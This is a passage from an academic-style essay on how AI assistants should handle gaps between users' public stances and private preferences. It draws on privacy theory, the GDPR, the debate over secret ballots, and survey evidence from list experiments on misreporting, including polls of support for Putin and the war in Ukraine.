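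The study had only 12 participants, many of them experienced with technology, so it shows how some people reason but not how common each view is. Participants could describe only what they had noticed, so the interviews could have missed inferences that an assistant drew silently. Such inferences may be common. An analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, cited by Taheri and colleagues, found that the system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking.

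### Three rules of confidentiality

"Keep it confidential" can mean that the assistant shouldn't infer Maya's preference, may infer it but not use it, or may use it but not disclose it to anyone else. Each rule has a different downside for her.

**A ban on inference** protects what Maya thinks as well as what she says. Garzón Valdés (2003), in *Intimacy, Privacy and Publicity*, places thoughts in an intimate sphere, distinct from a private sphere whose boundary depends on convention. Another reason for a ban is Nissenbaum's point that the norms for a raw fact don't automatically cover what someone can derive from it. Customers may accept that the retailer Target keeps their purchase history but still be shocked that it can tell from this who is pregnant. She suggests that the stricter norms for the derived fact may justify tighter limits on the raw one. Maya's search for her notice period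 might then deserve the same protection as the reluctance it hints at.

The ban does not disadvantage her when she asks how to refuse, because she has stated her preference. If she asks only for a moving timetable, the assistant may leave out a useful withdrawal date, unless it gives everyone that date. She could also lose confidentiality. Suppose a colleague's assistant asks hers about her commitments for next year, and hers mentions the two-year lease. Because her assistant has not inferred her wishes, it does not recognize that the lease would reveal them.

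A rule that let the assistant infer Maya's preference but not use it would stop the assistant from steering her or bringing up her reluctance at odd moments. But she would bear the risk that a hacker, a court or her employer might obtain the record, and get nothing in return. The assistant couldn't even keep quiet about the lease to protect her, since that would mean using what it had inferred. The rule is also hard to express in terms of contextual integrity, because the theory's five parts describe information moving between parties, and no information moves when an assistant consults what it already holds. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, urged her to add a part covering how information is used, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

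The rule makes more sense as a temporary measure. Taheri and colleagues propose that an assistant show a person what it has inferred about a disability and let them confirm, correct or discard it. If the assistant did the same with preferences, it would not use a guess in its advice to Maya until she had confirmed it. It would also confront her with a conclusion she might not want to discuss.

**Use but do not disclose.** Under this approach, Maya gets the draft refusal and the tailored timetable, and the assistant knows to leave out the lease. The danger is that other people could learn her secret. Leakage is direct when an assistant states a user's secret to someone else, and inferential when it never states the secret but its words or actions let someone else work it out. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party says that the first person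 to confess to him admitted a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions that he was the first to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, though neither is enough alone. Maya's assistant could leak her secret by inference if it declined a tour of the new office on the grounds that her next two years are settled. Researchers have built tests of how well models keep secrets.

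When Maya has told the assistant a preference, the best rule seems to be to use it without disclosing it. The case for this rule is weaker when the assistant has only guessed the preference, because the guess may be wrong and Maya may not know there is anything to correct.

### Inferred sensitive data in EU law

European law comes close to banning inference about certain topics. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, some biometric data, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and using data as well as disclosing it, so the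 prohibition can apply even if a company keeps what it learns to itself.

In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-184/20 that the article also protects data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published information from the declarations online. Readers can often infer someone's sexual orientation from the name of their spouse or partner, so the Court held that publishing such information amounts to processing sensitive data.

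The Court applied the same broad reading in October 2024, in case C-21/23. It held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines contain health data even when the medicines are only probably for the customer. This matters for assistants because their inferences are usually no more than probable. A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would have narrowed Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, but the version published that November left this change out.

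Article 9 of the GDPR covers many serious cases of preference falsification, because people have strong reasons to hide what they want in politics, religion and sexuality. Its exception for data a person has made public arguably applies to the political stance of a citizen who marches for the ruling party, but an assistant's conclusion that he despises the party would need another justification. Maya's wish to stay in her city falls outside Article 9, though the GDPR's general rules still apply to it. Article 9 would become relevant if the assistant concluded that she wanted to stay for medical treatment.

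### Leaving the pressure in place

Keeping Maya's preference confidential may be bad for her colleagues. If they are hiding the same wish and every assistant keeps each secret, they all go on feeling the same pressure.

Overcoming Bias argues that privacy can make the pressure worse. It says the conflicts that Nagel wants reticence to prevent come mainly from other social norms. If people expect a betrayed spouse to leave, one who wants to stay must hide what she knows. People who expect to evade a norm in private also mind less if it becomes stricter, because they can sound virtuous by supporting it and gain an advantage over those who can't evade it as easily. By this reasoning, an assistant that helps Maya avoid the move while she keeps praising it makes things harder for a colleague without such help. The post concedes that privacy can protect people from norms that have become too strict.

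Someone might conclude that Maya ought to speak up. *The Duty to Have Courage* (Littner, 2025) discusses Martin, a young man who appears to be harmed by stigma about male dancers, and connects his situation with passing, which means being taken for a member of a group that doesn't bear the stigma. Littner argues that people who are dominant in some respects and marginalised in others are uniquely able to bring about justice, because their existence challenges stereotypes. An ambitious, well-regarded employee who openly refused to relocate might also challenge the belief that ambitious people move.

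Maya could accept all of this and still object to her assistant exposing her. She would bear the penalty while her colleagues shared the benefit. Even if she has a duty to be brave, her assistant can't fulfil it for her, since it takes no courage to have someone else reveal your secret. Exposure might not relieve the pressure, either. If her firm punished her, her colleagues would learn to hide their doubts more carefully, from their assistants as well as from one another. The assistant can instead help her sound out a colleague she trusts, or draft an honest statement for her to use if she decides to take the risk.

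This reply is much weaker for the landlord, because his applicants bear the risk. In *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, a review of the collection that includes Nagel's essay, Gardner explains that Nagel wanted liberals to leave people's illiberal private attitudes alone and focus on how people must treat each other. Gardner adds that Nagel knew appeals to privacy had hidden terrible abuses, and that he did not excuse injustices inflicted in private. By that standard, the assistant can keep the landlord's prejudice to itself but must refuse to write his screening criteria.

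The assistant has a strong reason to refuse the landlord's request, but it is harder to say whether it should also report him, because the reason for doing so is weaker. Nissenbaum allows information to flow against the subject's interests when the purposes of the setting require it, as when public health officials need patients' information to contain a disease. The purpose of housing law might justify a report in the same way. But a request for criteria doesn't show that the landlord has turned anyone away, and if assistants reported people for what they asked, other users would stop asking candid questions.

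## The case for deferring to the public stance

The landlord's public endorsement of equal treatment is better than his private wish. An assistant that followed only what he says in front of others would never write his screening criteria. Daniel's friends know him as more generous than he seems now, when he asks about his budget. People who want an assistant to defer to the public stance generalise from cases like these. They argue that people sometimes publicly commit to things they value above their own inclinations, that having to give reasons improves what people ask for, that some private wishes deserve no help, and that the wish to fit in is as real as any other. These arguments are independent, and not all of them support deference.

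### Commitments that go against inclination

Economists often assume that people choose whatever serves them best. Sen (1977) attacked that assumption in *Rational Fools*, targeting the economist Francis Edgeworth's principle that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen distinguished sympathy, in which someone else's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, in which you choose something you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative. He wrote that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare "may be just one" (quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments*, 2012).

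If Daniel's pledge was a commitment in this sense, he may have meant it even though he privately asked for a way out. His request shows that giving is a sacrifice for him, which he presumably knew when he pledged.

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. In *Laundering preferences* (online edition, 2010), the political theorist Robert Goodin concludes from such cases that if weakness of will leads someone to act on a preference he wishes he didn't have, a decision-maker can disregard it and still follow the person's own ranking of his preferences. Elsewhere in the same book, Goodin argues that a smoker's failed attempts to quit are better evidence of her deeper preferences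 than the cigarettes she smokes.

Daniel's pledge may be like an attempt to quit. Someone who expects to waver has a good reason to make a promise in front of his friends, but so does someone who wants to be admired. The assistant can't tell from his public pledge which he was. It would learn more from what he did when nobody was watching. If he had given away a tenth of his income for two years before telling anyone, a wish for admiration could hardly explain the giving.

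Even a clear second-order desire doesn't settle what to do. Goodin concedes that if preferences differ only in strength, nothing favours a weak wish to be generous over a strong wish to keep the money. He thinks we can rank the generous wish higher only by appealing to something like the person's self-image and self-respect. But people also deceive themselves to protect their self-image, as the would-be volunteer did, so Daniel's flattering picture of himself may not be a commitment.

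Second-order desires don't always favour the public stance, either. Maya may wish she cared less about her colleagues' opinions, and that wish would support staying. Frankfurt's distinction therefore gives an assistant a reason to follow what a person endorses on reflection, which people may reveal in private.

If the assistant encourages Daniel to keep his pledge, it shouldn't tell him that giving is what is best for him. The philosopher David Sobel criticises accounts of well-being that include the satisfaction of moral preferences, because under them no one could knowingly sacrifice their well-being for a moral reason. Daniel's budget should show exactly what the pledge costs him.

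### Giving reasons in front of others

In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) criticises theories that treat politics as a way of adding up whatever people happen to want, by contrasting politics with shopping. A shopper doesn't have to justify her choice of bread, because it affects hardly anyone else, but a citizen who helps to choose a law affects other people, who may object to his reasons. Elster examines an alternative, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which public debate changes what people want.

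Elster identifies two premises behind this alternative. The first is that nobody in a public debate can argue for a policy just because it benefits them, so everyone must at least appear to care about the common good. The second is that people who keep talking this way eventually come to hold the preferences they first faked. Elster later wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

Goodin describes something similar in Thai villages. Anthropologists found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that the community's interests counted for more as deliberation went on. In his view, people have several preference orderings and use different ones in different roles, so he doesn't conclude that the villagers had discovered their true preferences. A villager might want a road past his house when he thinks as a householder and a school when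 he thinks as a member of the village, without pretending in either case.

This seriously challenges the weighted-average formula, which assumes that each person has only one private preference. If Goodin is right, an audience sometimes brings out a different preference that the person also holds.

But an audience can also make people's preferences worse. Elster worries that people may change their preferences only to reduce the strain between what they say and what they think, and he doesn't consider such preferences autonomous. This process could make a prejudiced landlord fair, but it could also make a citizen of a one-party state loyal. Elster hopes that people who have to speak in terms of reasons also expose themselves to reasons. Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, supports openness but accepts that it can encourage rhetoric and replace discussion with conformity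 or bargaining. He draws on negotiations over Belgium's state reform in 2010 and 2011.

Maya's announcement had none of the benefits of a debate. Nobody asked her why she wanted to move or offered her a reason to go, and she made up her partner's excitement. Daniel's friends congratulated him without discussing whether a tenth was the right amount. An assistant that gives public stances extra weight because public reasoning improves them should first check that such reasoning took place.

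It could instead ask whether the person could defend the private wish to those it affects. Maya might find it awkward to tell her colleagues that she wants to stay in her city, but they would recognise it as a reason. The landlord couldn't justify his wish to the applicants he wants to exclude because of their ethnicity. This test uses Elster's insight without relying on what either person said in public.

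### Preferences that should not count

The economist John Harsanyi based his moral theory on satisfying people's preferences, but he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that our duty to help other people get what they want comes from our goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Harsanyi still regarded a malicious person as a member of the moral community whose other interests count.

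Goodin distinguishes two ways of dealing with such preferences. An output filter rules out certain results no matter who wants them, as a right against discrimination does. An input filter leaves certain preferences out of the calculation. He thinks we need input filters too, because a government that weighs a degrading preference has already insulted the people it degrades, even if a right later prevents the result.

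Goodin also tries to justify these filters using the person's other preferences. People may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same. The landlord, for example, would presumably object if a bank used his ethnicity against him. Goodin even argues that a sadist implicitly wants society to respect his victims' dignity, since otherwise humiliating them would be no more satisfying than kicking a dog. This argument is ingenious, but it doesn't apply to a landlord who only wants certain people to live elsewhere.

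Harsanyi's list doesn't clearly cover the landlord, because the landlord may not be malicious. If he wrongly believes that members of the group pay their rent late, Harsanyi would still set his preference aside, because he thought we should consider what people would want if they had the relevant facts. But if the landlord's existing tenants are prejudiced and really would leave if he rented to a member of the group, his motive is money and his information is correct. An input filter aimed at malice or error would let his preference through, and the applicants would still lose the flat.

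An output filter works in all these versions. The assistant can refuse to write criteria designed to exclude an ethnic group without deciding why the landlord wants them. But it must check the criteria's effect as well as their wording, because the landlord is asking for criteria that disguise the exclusion. Goodin acknowledged the same problem with his suggestion to stop legislators from voicing racist preferences in debate, since they could still pass racist laws by giving other justifications.

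None of this supports deferring to the public stance, because whether a preference harms others doesn't depend on whether someone expressed it in public. For example, a landlord might assure his neighbours that he turns away an ethnic minority, as they expect him to, then privately ask his assistant for fair criteria for choosing tenants. An assistant that deferred to his public stance would help him discriminate, while one that refused to serve harmful preferences would help him treat applicants fairly.

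The assistant can decline the original landlord's request and offer lawful criteria while still believing that he would prefer the unlawful ones. If it took his endorsement of equal treatment at face value, it might assure an applicant that he is keen to treat everyone fairly, giving false comfort to someone he wants to exclude.

### Wanting to fit in

People care a great deal about approval, so an assistant trying to find out what someone really wants should not treat the desire for it as noise. Brennan and Pettit (1990), in *Unveiling the Vote*, follow Harsanyi in assuming that economic gain and social acceptance explain much of what people do. An assistant that ignored social acceptance would misunderstand most of its users.

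Elster distinguishes "conformity", in which an urge to resemble others causes a desire, from "conformism", in which resembling others is itself what the person wants. Someone who grew up among football supporters may have come to love the game through conformity, while someone who is bored by football but wants to be one of the crowd is a conformist. Elster thinks conformity makes a desire less autonomous, though the desire may still be a good one.

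*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes instrumental social influences from constitutive ones. A social influence is instrumental when, for example, a person follows a norm because it is convenient. A parent's relationship with a child is constitutive because it is part of the parent's concern for the child. An assistant that removed every social influence from a parent's wishes would remove some of the most important wishes.

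Constitutive wishes generally pass the test for a private preference, because the parent would still care about the child if nobody could reward or punish her for it. The wish for approval fails the test because approval is itself a reward. If we ask what Maya would choose without an audience, we learn where she wants to live but not how much she values her colleagues' good opinion, though both are real preferences.

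However, a want shouldn't decide the matter just because it is real. A hostage really wants not to be shot, which explains why he obeys his captors but doesn't make his captivity his choice. Maya's desire for esteem also differs from a desire to move, because moving is only one way to get esteem. Suppose she values staying at 60 and her colleagues' full esteem at 40. She gets 40 if she moves and 60 if she bluntly refuses. If she refuses but offers to spend a month training the new staff, she might keep 25 of the 40 and get 85 in total.

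Counting her wish to fit in therefore lets the assistant help her refuse more effectively. It could also change whether she should refuse. If her colleagues' esteem were worth 70 and she could keep it only by moving, she would do better to move, and the assistant would be wrong to dismiss her public yes as fear.

### The secret ballot

Reformers and philosophers have long argued about whether people choose better when others can see them. According to *Why Vote in Secret?*, the secret, state-printed ballot spread across the United States between 1888 and 1900. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights calls for a secret vote or an equivalent free procedure. The main argument for secrecy is that employers can't punish votes they can't see, and bribers can't check that they got the votes they paid for.

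John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot in 1861. He thought many voters have one set of preferences on private grounds and another on public grounds, and that they should vote on public grounds, as a juror decides a verdict. Because a vote is a power over other people, he thought those people should be able to see how voters used it. Mill accepted that secrecy had made sense when landlords and employers could dictate votes, but he believed voters' own selfishness had since become the greater danger.

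Brennan and Pettit revived his position by arguing that even secret votes don't reliably reveal what people want. They imagine a middle-class American choosing between George Bush and Michael Dukakis for president. He would be $12,000 better off under Bush, and on favourable assumptions he has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election. Voting for Bush is therefore worth

$12,000 × 1/12,000 = $1

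to him. If his friends admire people who care about the poor, being able to tell them honestly that he voted for Dukakis may be worth more than a dollar. He may then vote against the outcome he prefers, even though nobody can see his ballot.

Secrecy therefore doesn't produce votes that express people's preferences about the outcome. Brennan and Pettit would rather have voters express their judgement of the public good, and they think open voting would encourage this because people would want to cast votes they could defend to others. Their case depends on preventing bribery, intimidation and blackmail without secret ballots, which they believe many societies today can do.

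That condition is probably too weak. Bursztyn and Fasnacht's voting experiment at Berkeley suggests that ordinary disapproval can silence people without a bribe or a threat. Open voting would also expose people mostly to those they know, because few would look up a random stranger but many would look up a relative, an employee or a neighbour. The middle-class voter would then answer to his friends more than to the public. If they admired tax cuts instead of concern for the poor, the same desire for acceptance would push him towards Bush. Open voting would therefore improve his vote only if his friends' opinions were better than his own.

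Some positions fall between full openness and full secrecy. Lever, in *The Democratic Duties of Voters*, accepts that voters have duties to other people but denies that they have a claim to hold one another accountable. Vermeule (2015), in *Open-Secret Voting*, proposes combining an open and a secret vote in one procedure, so that the same group gives a second opinion. An assistant that has both a user's public stance and their private request is in a somewhat similar position. If the two conflict, the assistant has reason to look more closely and should not automatically favor either. But voters in Vermeule's procedure know they are casting both votes, whereas an assistant may have inferred the private preference from data that the user never meant as a vote. *An Open Democracy*, a Danish doctoral thesis, asks how much of this data anyone should collect, since it makes citizens' political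 preferences easier to calculate and so raises problems for secret voting.

Mill's argument for openness depends on how much power a choice gives someone over others, which differs across the three cases. The landlord decides who gets a home, so the applicants have a strong claim to hold him accountable. Daniel mainly decides about his own money, though a charity may have planned around his pledge. Maya's choice affects her colleagues much less than it affects her. Her decision is also certain to determine where she lives, so if moving would cost her $12,000, she has to count the whole amount, whereas Brennan and Pettit's voter can discount the outcome.

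### Norms for an assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. On this view, neither a user's private preference nor their public stance is the final standard. The paper points out that much current training already works this way, because people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they personally want them.

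The paper suggests holding a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to be certain about what someone wants. It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and it respects their values, which can take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people, so it may try to dissuade an angry user from harming someone and refuse to help.

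| Case | Deferring to the public stance | Following a good assistant's norms |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Prepare the move | Help her refuse while protecting her standing with colleagues |
| Daniel | Hold him to the pledge | Answer his questions, recall his own reasons for pledging, and leave the decision to him |
| The landlord | Write fair criteria | Refuse the discriminatory criteria and offer fair ones |

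Daniel's case is the most difficult because two parts of the ideal conflict. If generosity is one of his values, the assistant might give it priority over his request for a way out. If he faces a hard choice between generosity and security, the assistant should stay neutral. The paper's ideal doesn't specify which description is right. The answer in the table is the cautious one because it gives Daniel what he needs for either decision.

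Someone also has to decide what the norms are. If Maya's firm provides her assistant, the firm has a stake in how it behaves and might propose that it help staff keep the commitments they make at work. This harmless-sounding norm would have the assistant arrange her move. The paper recognises that many social norms are oppressive, and it favours approaches based on agreement, including the contractualist idea that people can veto principles they could reasonably reject. Maya could reasonably reject a rule that treated her reluctant yes in a meeting as an instruction to her assistant, but she might not dare to say so while negotiating with her employer.

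### Giving control to whoever applies the pressure

Suppose Maya's manager opens a meeting by reading out the names of people who have volunteered to relocate, then asks who else is coming. Maya says she is. An assistant that defers to her public stance gives notice on her lease and books a removal van. The manager has then caused Maya to spend money and move home by asking a question in front of her colleagues.

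Without such an assistant, Maya could still get out of her public yes by putting off the form, speaking quietly to human resources or waiting for the plan to collapse. A secret ballot similarly lets a bribed voter take the money and vote as he likes. An assistant that carries out public stances takes this freedom away. In a one-party state, it would sign its user up for the next march even if he privately opposed it. Employers who learned that assistants worked this way would have a reason to ask for every agreement in public.

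If a defender of deference limited it to stances that people take freely, the assistant would have to find out whether Maya spoke freely. To do that, it would have to consider her private request for help with refusing, which deference requires it to ignore. It would then be weighing her public and private statements against each other rather than deferring to either.

Maya's public statement still matters because other people may have relied on it. A colleague may have turned down the post because Maya seemed to want it, and the firm may have stopped looking for anyone else. The assistant therefore has a reason to encourage Maya to refuse soon and to help her give the colleague a chance to reconsider.

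## How often people misreport what they want

How suspicious an assistant should be of what people say they want depends partly on how common preference falsification is. An assistant that expected everyone to hide their wishes would infer hidden wishes even in people who were being honest.

Survey researchers have spent decades trying to measure how often people misreport what they want. This is hard because someone who hides a view from the neighbours may hide it from an interviewer too. One solution is to let people answer in a way that conceals each person's view but still lets the researcher work out how many people hold it.

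### The list experiment

Suppose a large firm wants to know how many of its staff support its relocation plan. It splits them at random into two groups. One group sees a list of four unrelated proposals, such as a cheaper canteen, and the other sees the same four plus the relocation plan. Everyone reports only how many proposals they support. The first group supports 2.0 on average and the second 2.4. Because the groups were split at random, the extra 0.4 must come from the relocation plan, which means about 40% of the staff support it. If 60% say they support it when the firm asks them directly, the gap is about 20 percentage points.

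*Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out the two assumptions this reasoning needs. Adding the sensitive item must not change how people respond to the other items, and people must report their totals truthfully. Someone who supports none of the five proposals also can't hide her view of the plan, because an answer of zero reveals that she opposes it. Researchers try to prevent this by mixing popular items with unpopular ones.

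The 20-point gap is also a net figure. It would be the same whether 20 in every hundred employees feigned support or 30 feigned support while 10 hid real support from colleagues who hate the plan.

### Warner's randomised response

The list experiment builds on an older idea, the randomised response technique that Warner introduced in 1965. Each respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on "I support the plan", and otherwise on "I do not support the plan". She says only whether the statement is true of her. If π is the share of people who support the plan, the share who answer "true" is

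λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose p is 0.7 and 46% of the staff answer "true". Then π = (0.46 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.4, so 40% support the plan.

A single answer still reveals a little. Of every hundred employees, 40 support the plan and 60 don't. 28 of the supporters and 18 of the others answer "true", so someone who gives that answer has a 61% chance (28 in 46) of being a supporter. Moving p closer to one half would protect employees better but make the estimate less precise, and at exactly one half the answers would contain no information.

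Some people lie even with this protection. *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026) simulates lying in a related design and finds that the confidence interval remains reliable. The paper calls these results preliminary and assumes boasting and shame matter equally. Lies in opposite directions should partly cancel out, so the result is less reassuring about a one-party state, where nearly everyone who lies has reason to lie in the same direction.

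### Three decades of list experiments

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) provide the best evidence on the size of the gap in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. They tried to collect every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017 and found 487 in 154 papers. For 264 of these, they had a list estimate, a direct estimate and a prediction about which way people would misreport. They subtracted the list estimate from the direct estimate and averaged the differences by topic. A positive number in the table means that more people claimed the attitude or behaviour when asked directly.

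| Topic | Experiments | Average gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Opposition to an authoritarian regime | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice against gay people | 16 | −1 | −8 to +6 |

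Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically smaller than 10 points. That holds best for things people might want to deny, where the bias averaged 4 points across 196 experiments. For things people might want to claim, it averaged 12 points across 68 experiments, nearly a third of which were about authoritarian regimes.

The results on prejudice surprised the researchers. People seemed to report their racial, religious and sexual prejudices about as readily when asked directly as when answering through a list. They may have been honest, at least about the narrow attitudes in these questions, or the list may not have made them feel safe enough to admit more. Because a list only hides answers from other people, it would also miss anyone who, like the would-be volunteer, sincerely believes his own flattering answer.

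Some misreporting has nothing to do with an audience. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Blair and colleagues think most errors of this kind come from poor memory rather than embarrassment, though their estimate for turnout is too uncertain to show whether that is true of voting.

Even within one topic, misreporting can depend on how the question is worded. In a survey after Kenya's 2007 elections, the list and the direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had let the money influence their vote. Respondents were apparently willing to admit receiving money but less willing to admit that it had swayed them.

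To explain such differences, Blair and colleagues propose that people misreport only when four conditions hold. They must have someone in mind who might judge or punish them, believe that this person could learn their answer and prefers a particular one, and expect bad consequences if they don't give it. A Russian who thinks the state is listening may meet all four conditions, while someone filling in an anonymous form about the office canteen probably meets none. These conditions describe in more detail what the audience weight in the earlier formula depends on, and they suggest that the weight is often close to zero.

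### How noisy the method is

The small averages in the table deserve some caution, because list experiments are very imprecise. If N people take part, half of them in each group, the variance of the estimate is

(π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C) / (N − 1)

where V is the variance of the count of harmless items and C is the covariance between that count and the true answer to the sensitive item. Blair and colleagues use typical values from past experiments, V = 0.75 and C = 0.025, with π = 0.5 and 2,000 people. The variance is then 3.35 / 1,999, which gives a standard error of about 4.1 points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people has a standard error of about 1.1 points. To be as precise as the direct question, the list experiment would need 28,000 people.

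A biased but precise estimate can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. According to the article's *Errata*, the direct question is the better choice in a survey of 1,000 people unless its bias exceeds 5.6 points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that asking directly would probably have been more accurate.

Blair and colleagues say their data can rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points on most topics, but not smaller ones. The bias in a particular setting may also differ greatly from the average. For support for authoritarian regimes, their model predicts that half of all true biases lie between 5 and 24 points.

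A small gap on these measures doesn't mean that people speak freely, either. Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) describes a poll by the think tank Populace and YouGov in which 61% of Americans admitted keeping their true opinions on sensitive topics to themselves. This is self-censorship, and many of them may never have said anything false.

### Support for Putin and the war in Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's popularity appeared to be mostly genuine in early 2015, even though Russians have good reason to fear the state. For *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues asked about 1,600 Russians that January how many politicians on a list they supported. The control list named three prominent party leaders, and the other list added Putin. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies that 81% supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did. The five-point difference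 was within the margin of error.

The same researchers repeated the exercise between November 2020 and June 2021, when the state had become more openly repressive. Between 63% and 69% of people told interviewers that they supported Putin, but the list estimates ranged from 40% to 54%. In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 84% said they supported him when asked directly, while the list estimate was 63%. This 21-point gap appears to reflect widespread fear.

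But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, also ran placebo lists about people whom Russians could safely like or dislike. In March 2021, support for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, was 56% in the direct question but 34% on the list. Support for the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was 61% in the direct question and 39% on the list. Few Russians would have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro. Frye and colleagues concluded that the method was probably lowering the figures, an effect they call artificial deflation, in which people undercount the items on longer lists.

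The June 2022 survey allows a rough correction for deflation, by subtracting the drop in Castro's support from the drop in Putin's. The lists of politicians lowered Castro's support by 14 points and Putin's by 21, which leaves 7 points that might be falsification. Lists of everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", lowered Castro's support by 31 points and Putin's by 29, which leaves nothing to attribute to falsification. The subtraction assumes that deflation is equal for both men, and Frye and colleagues warn that it may vary from one politician to another.

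Careless answering doesn't explain the pattern either. If some people picked numbers at random, the list estimates should move towards 50%. But support for Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate, moved away from 50%, falling from 30% in the direct question to 18% on the list.

In February 2021, just after the opposition politician Alexei Navalny was arrested, 20% of people openly said they supported him, and two lists gave estimates of 21% and 15%. If lists usually underestimate support, his true support was probably higher than 20%, and some of his supporters were hiding it. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification. They write that without the placebo lists, they might have made strong and possibly very wrong claims.

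Their warning also applies to research on the war. For *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), Chapkovski and Schaub surveyed 3,000 people in April 2022 through a Russian website that pays for small online tasks. When asked directly, 68% said they supported "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine", while the list method put support at 53%. The published version, *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), used different data and reported 71% and 61%. Deflation as large as Castro's could explain either gap.

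Deflation is a less natural explanation for one detail of the first survey. Among people who described themselves as willing to take risks, the two methods gave similar results. Among the more cautious half, support was 66% in the direct question and 46% on the list. Deflation should affect both groups equally, so the difference suggests that some of the cautious people were afraid. This is weak evidence, though, because comparing two halves of a sample adds noise to an already noisy method.

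All these surveys also miss the people who won't take part. In *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, Yudin (2024) reports the common complaint that dissatisfied people are afraid and refuse to talk to pollsters. Only 43% of the people approached in June 2022 cooperated, and no wording of the question can recover the views of the rest.

Chinese surveys show an even larger gap. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, support for the Communist Party was above 90% in direct questions but between 50% and 70% on lists. The paper urges scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China. Given the Russian placebo results, it would be safer to run placebo lists in China first. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes recent evidence that falsification under autocracies may be more limited than scholars assumed,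 and that direct questions sometimes perform better than lists.

### When researchers can check the records

A list experiment can be wrong in the other direction and miss something that people are hiding or have forgotten. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked people who take online surveys for pay whether they had ever used AI to help complete one. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The estimate from a pair of list experiments was 14.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison gave little evidence that people were hiding their AI use.

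The researchers then examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers on the same platform who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4% had used it on a study. About 63% of the survey group were weekly users too. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the survey group had used AI on a study, roughly three times the share that either method found.

Not everyone who failed to report using AI was necessarily lying. The 408 workers had completed more than 1,700 studies each on average, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of the submissions, so many could have forgotten the one time they used a chatbot. Those who donated their chat histories may also have been unusual. Still, the comparison shows that close agreement between a list experiment and a direct question is poor evidence that both are right. Chatbot use also leaves a record to check answers against, whereas there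 is no record of what Russians privately think of Putin.

### From a group's rate to one person

List experiments and randomised response deliberately hide individual answers. People may trust them for that reason, but it also means an assistant can't use the results to work out whether a particular user is pretending. If Maya's firm ran the invented survey from earlier, it would learn that 60% of its staff claim to support the relocation plan and only 40% really do, but it would not learn whether Maya really supports it.

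The rate of misreporting gives the assistant at most a starting probability, and only for people in a similar position. A figure for Russians answering questions about their president doesn't apply to an employee answering questions about a move. Even the right figure is easy to misuse. If nobody at the firm hides their support, 20 of every 60 employees who say yes are pretending, so an assistant that treated every yes as a pretence would be wrong about the other 40.

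## Are people more candid with an AI?

Unlike a survey, Maya's assistant has a private chat in which she asks how to refuse the move. Treating what she says there as her private preference assumes that people are more candid with a machine than with one another. They seem to be when they believe nobody is watching. But people may also hide their preferences from an AI if it assesses them or learns from them.

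### Believing that nobody is watching

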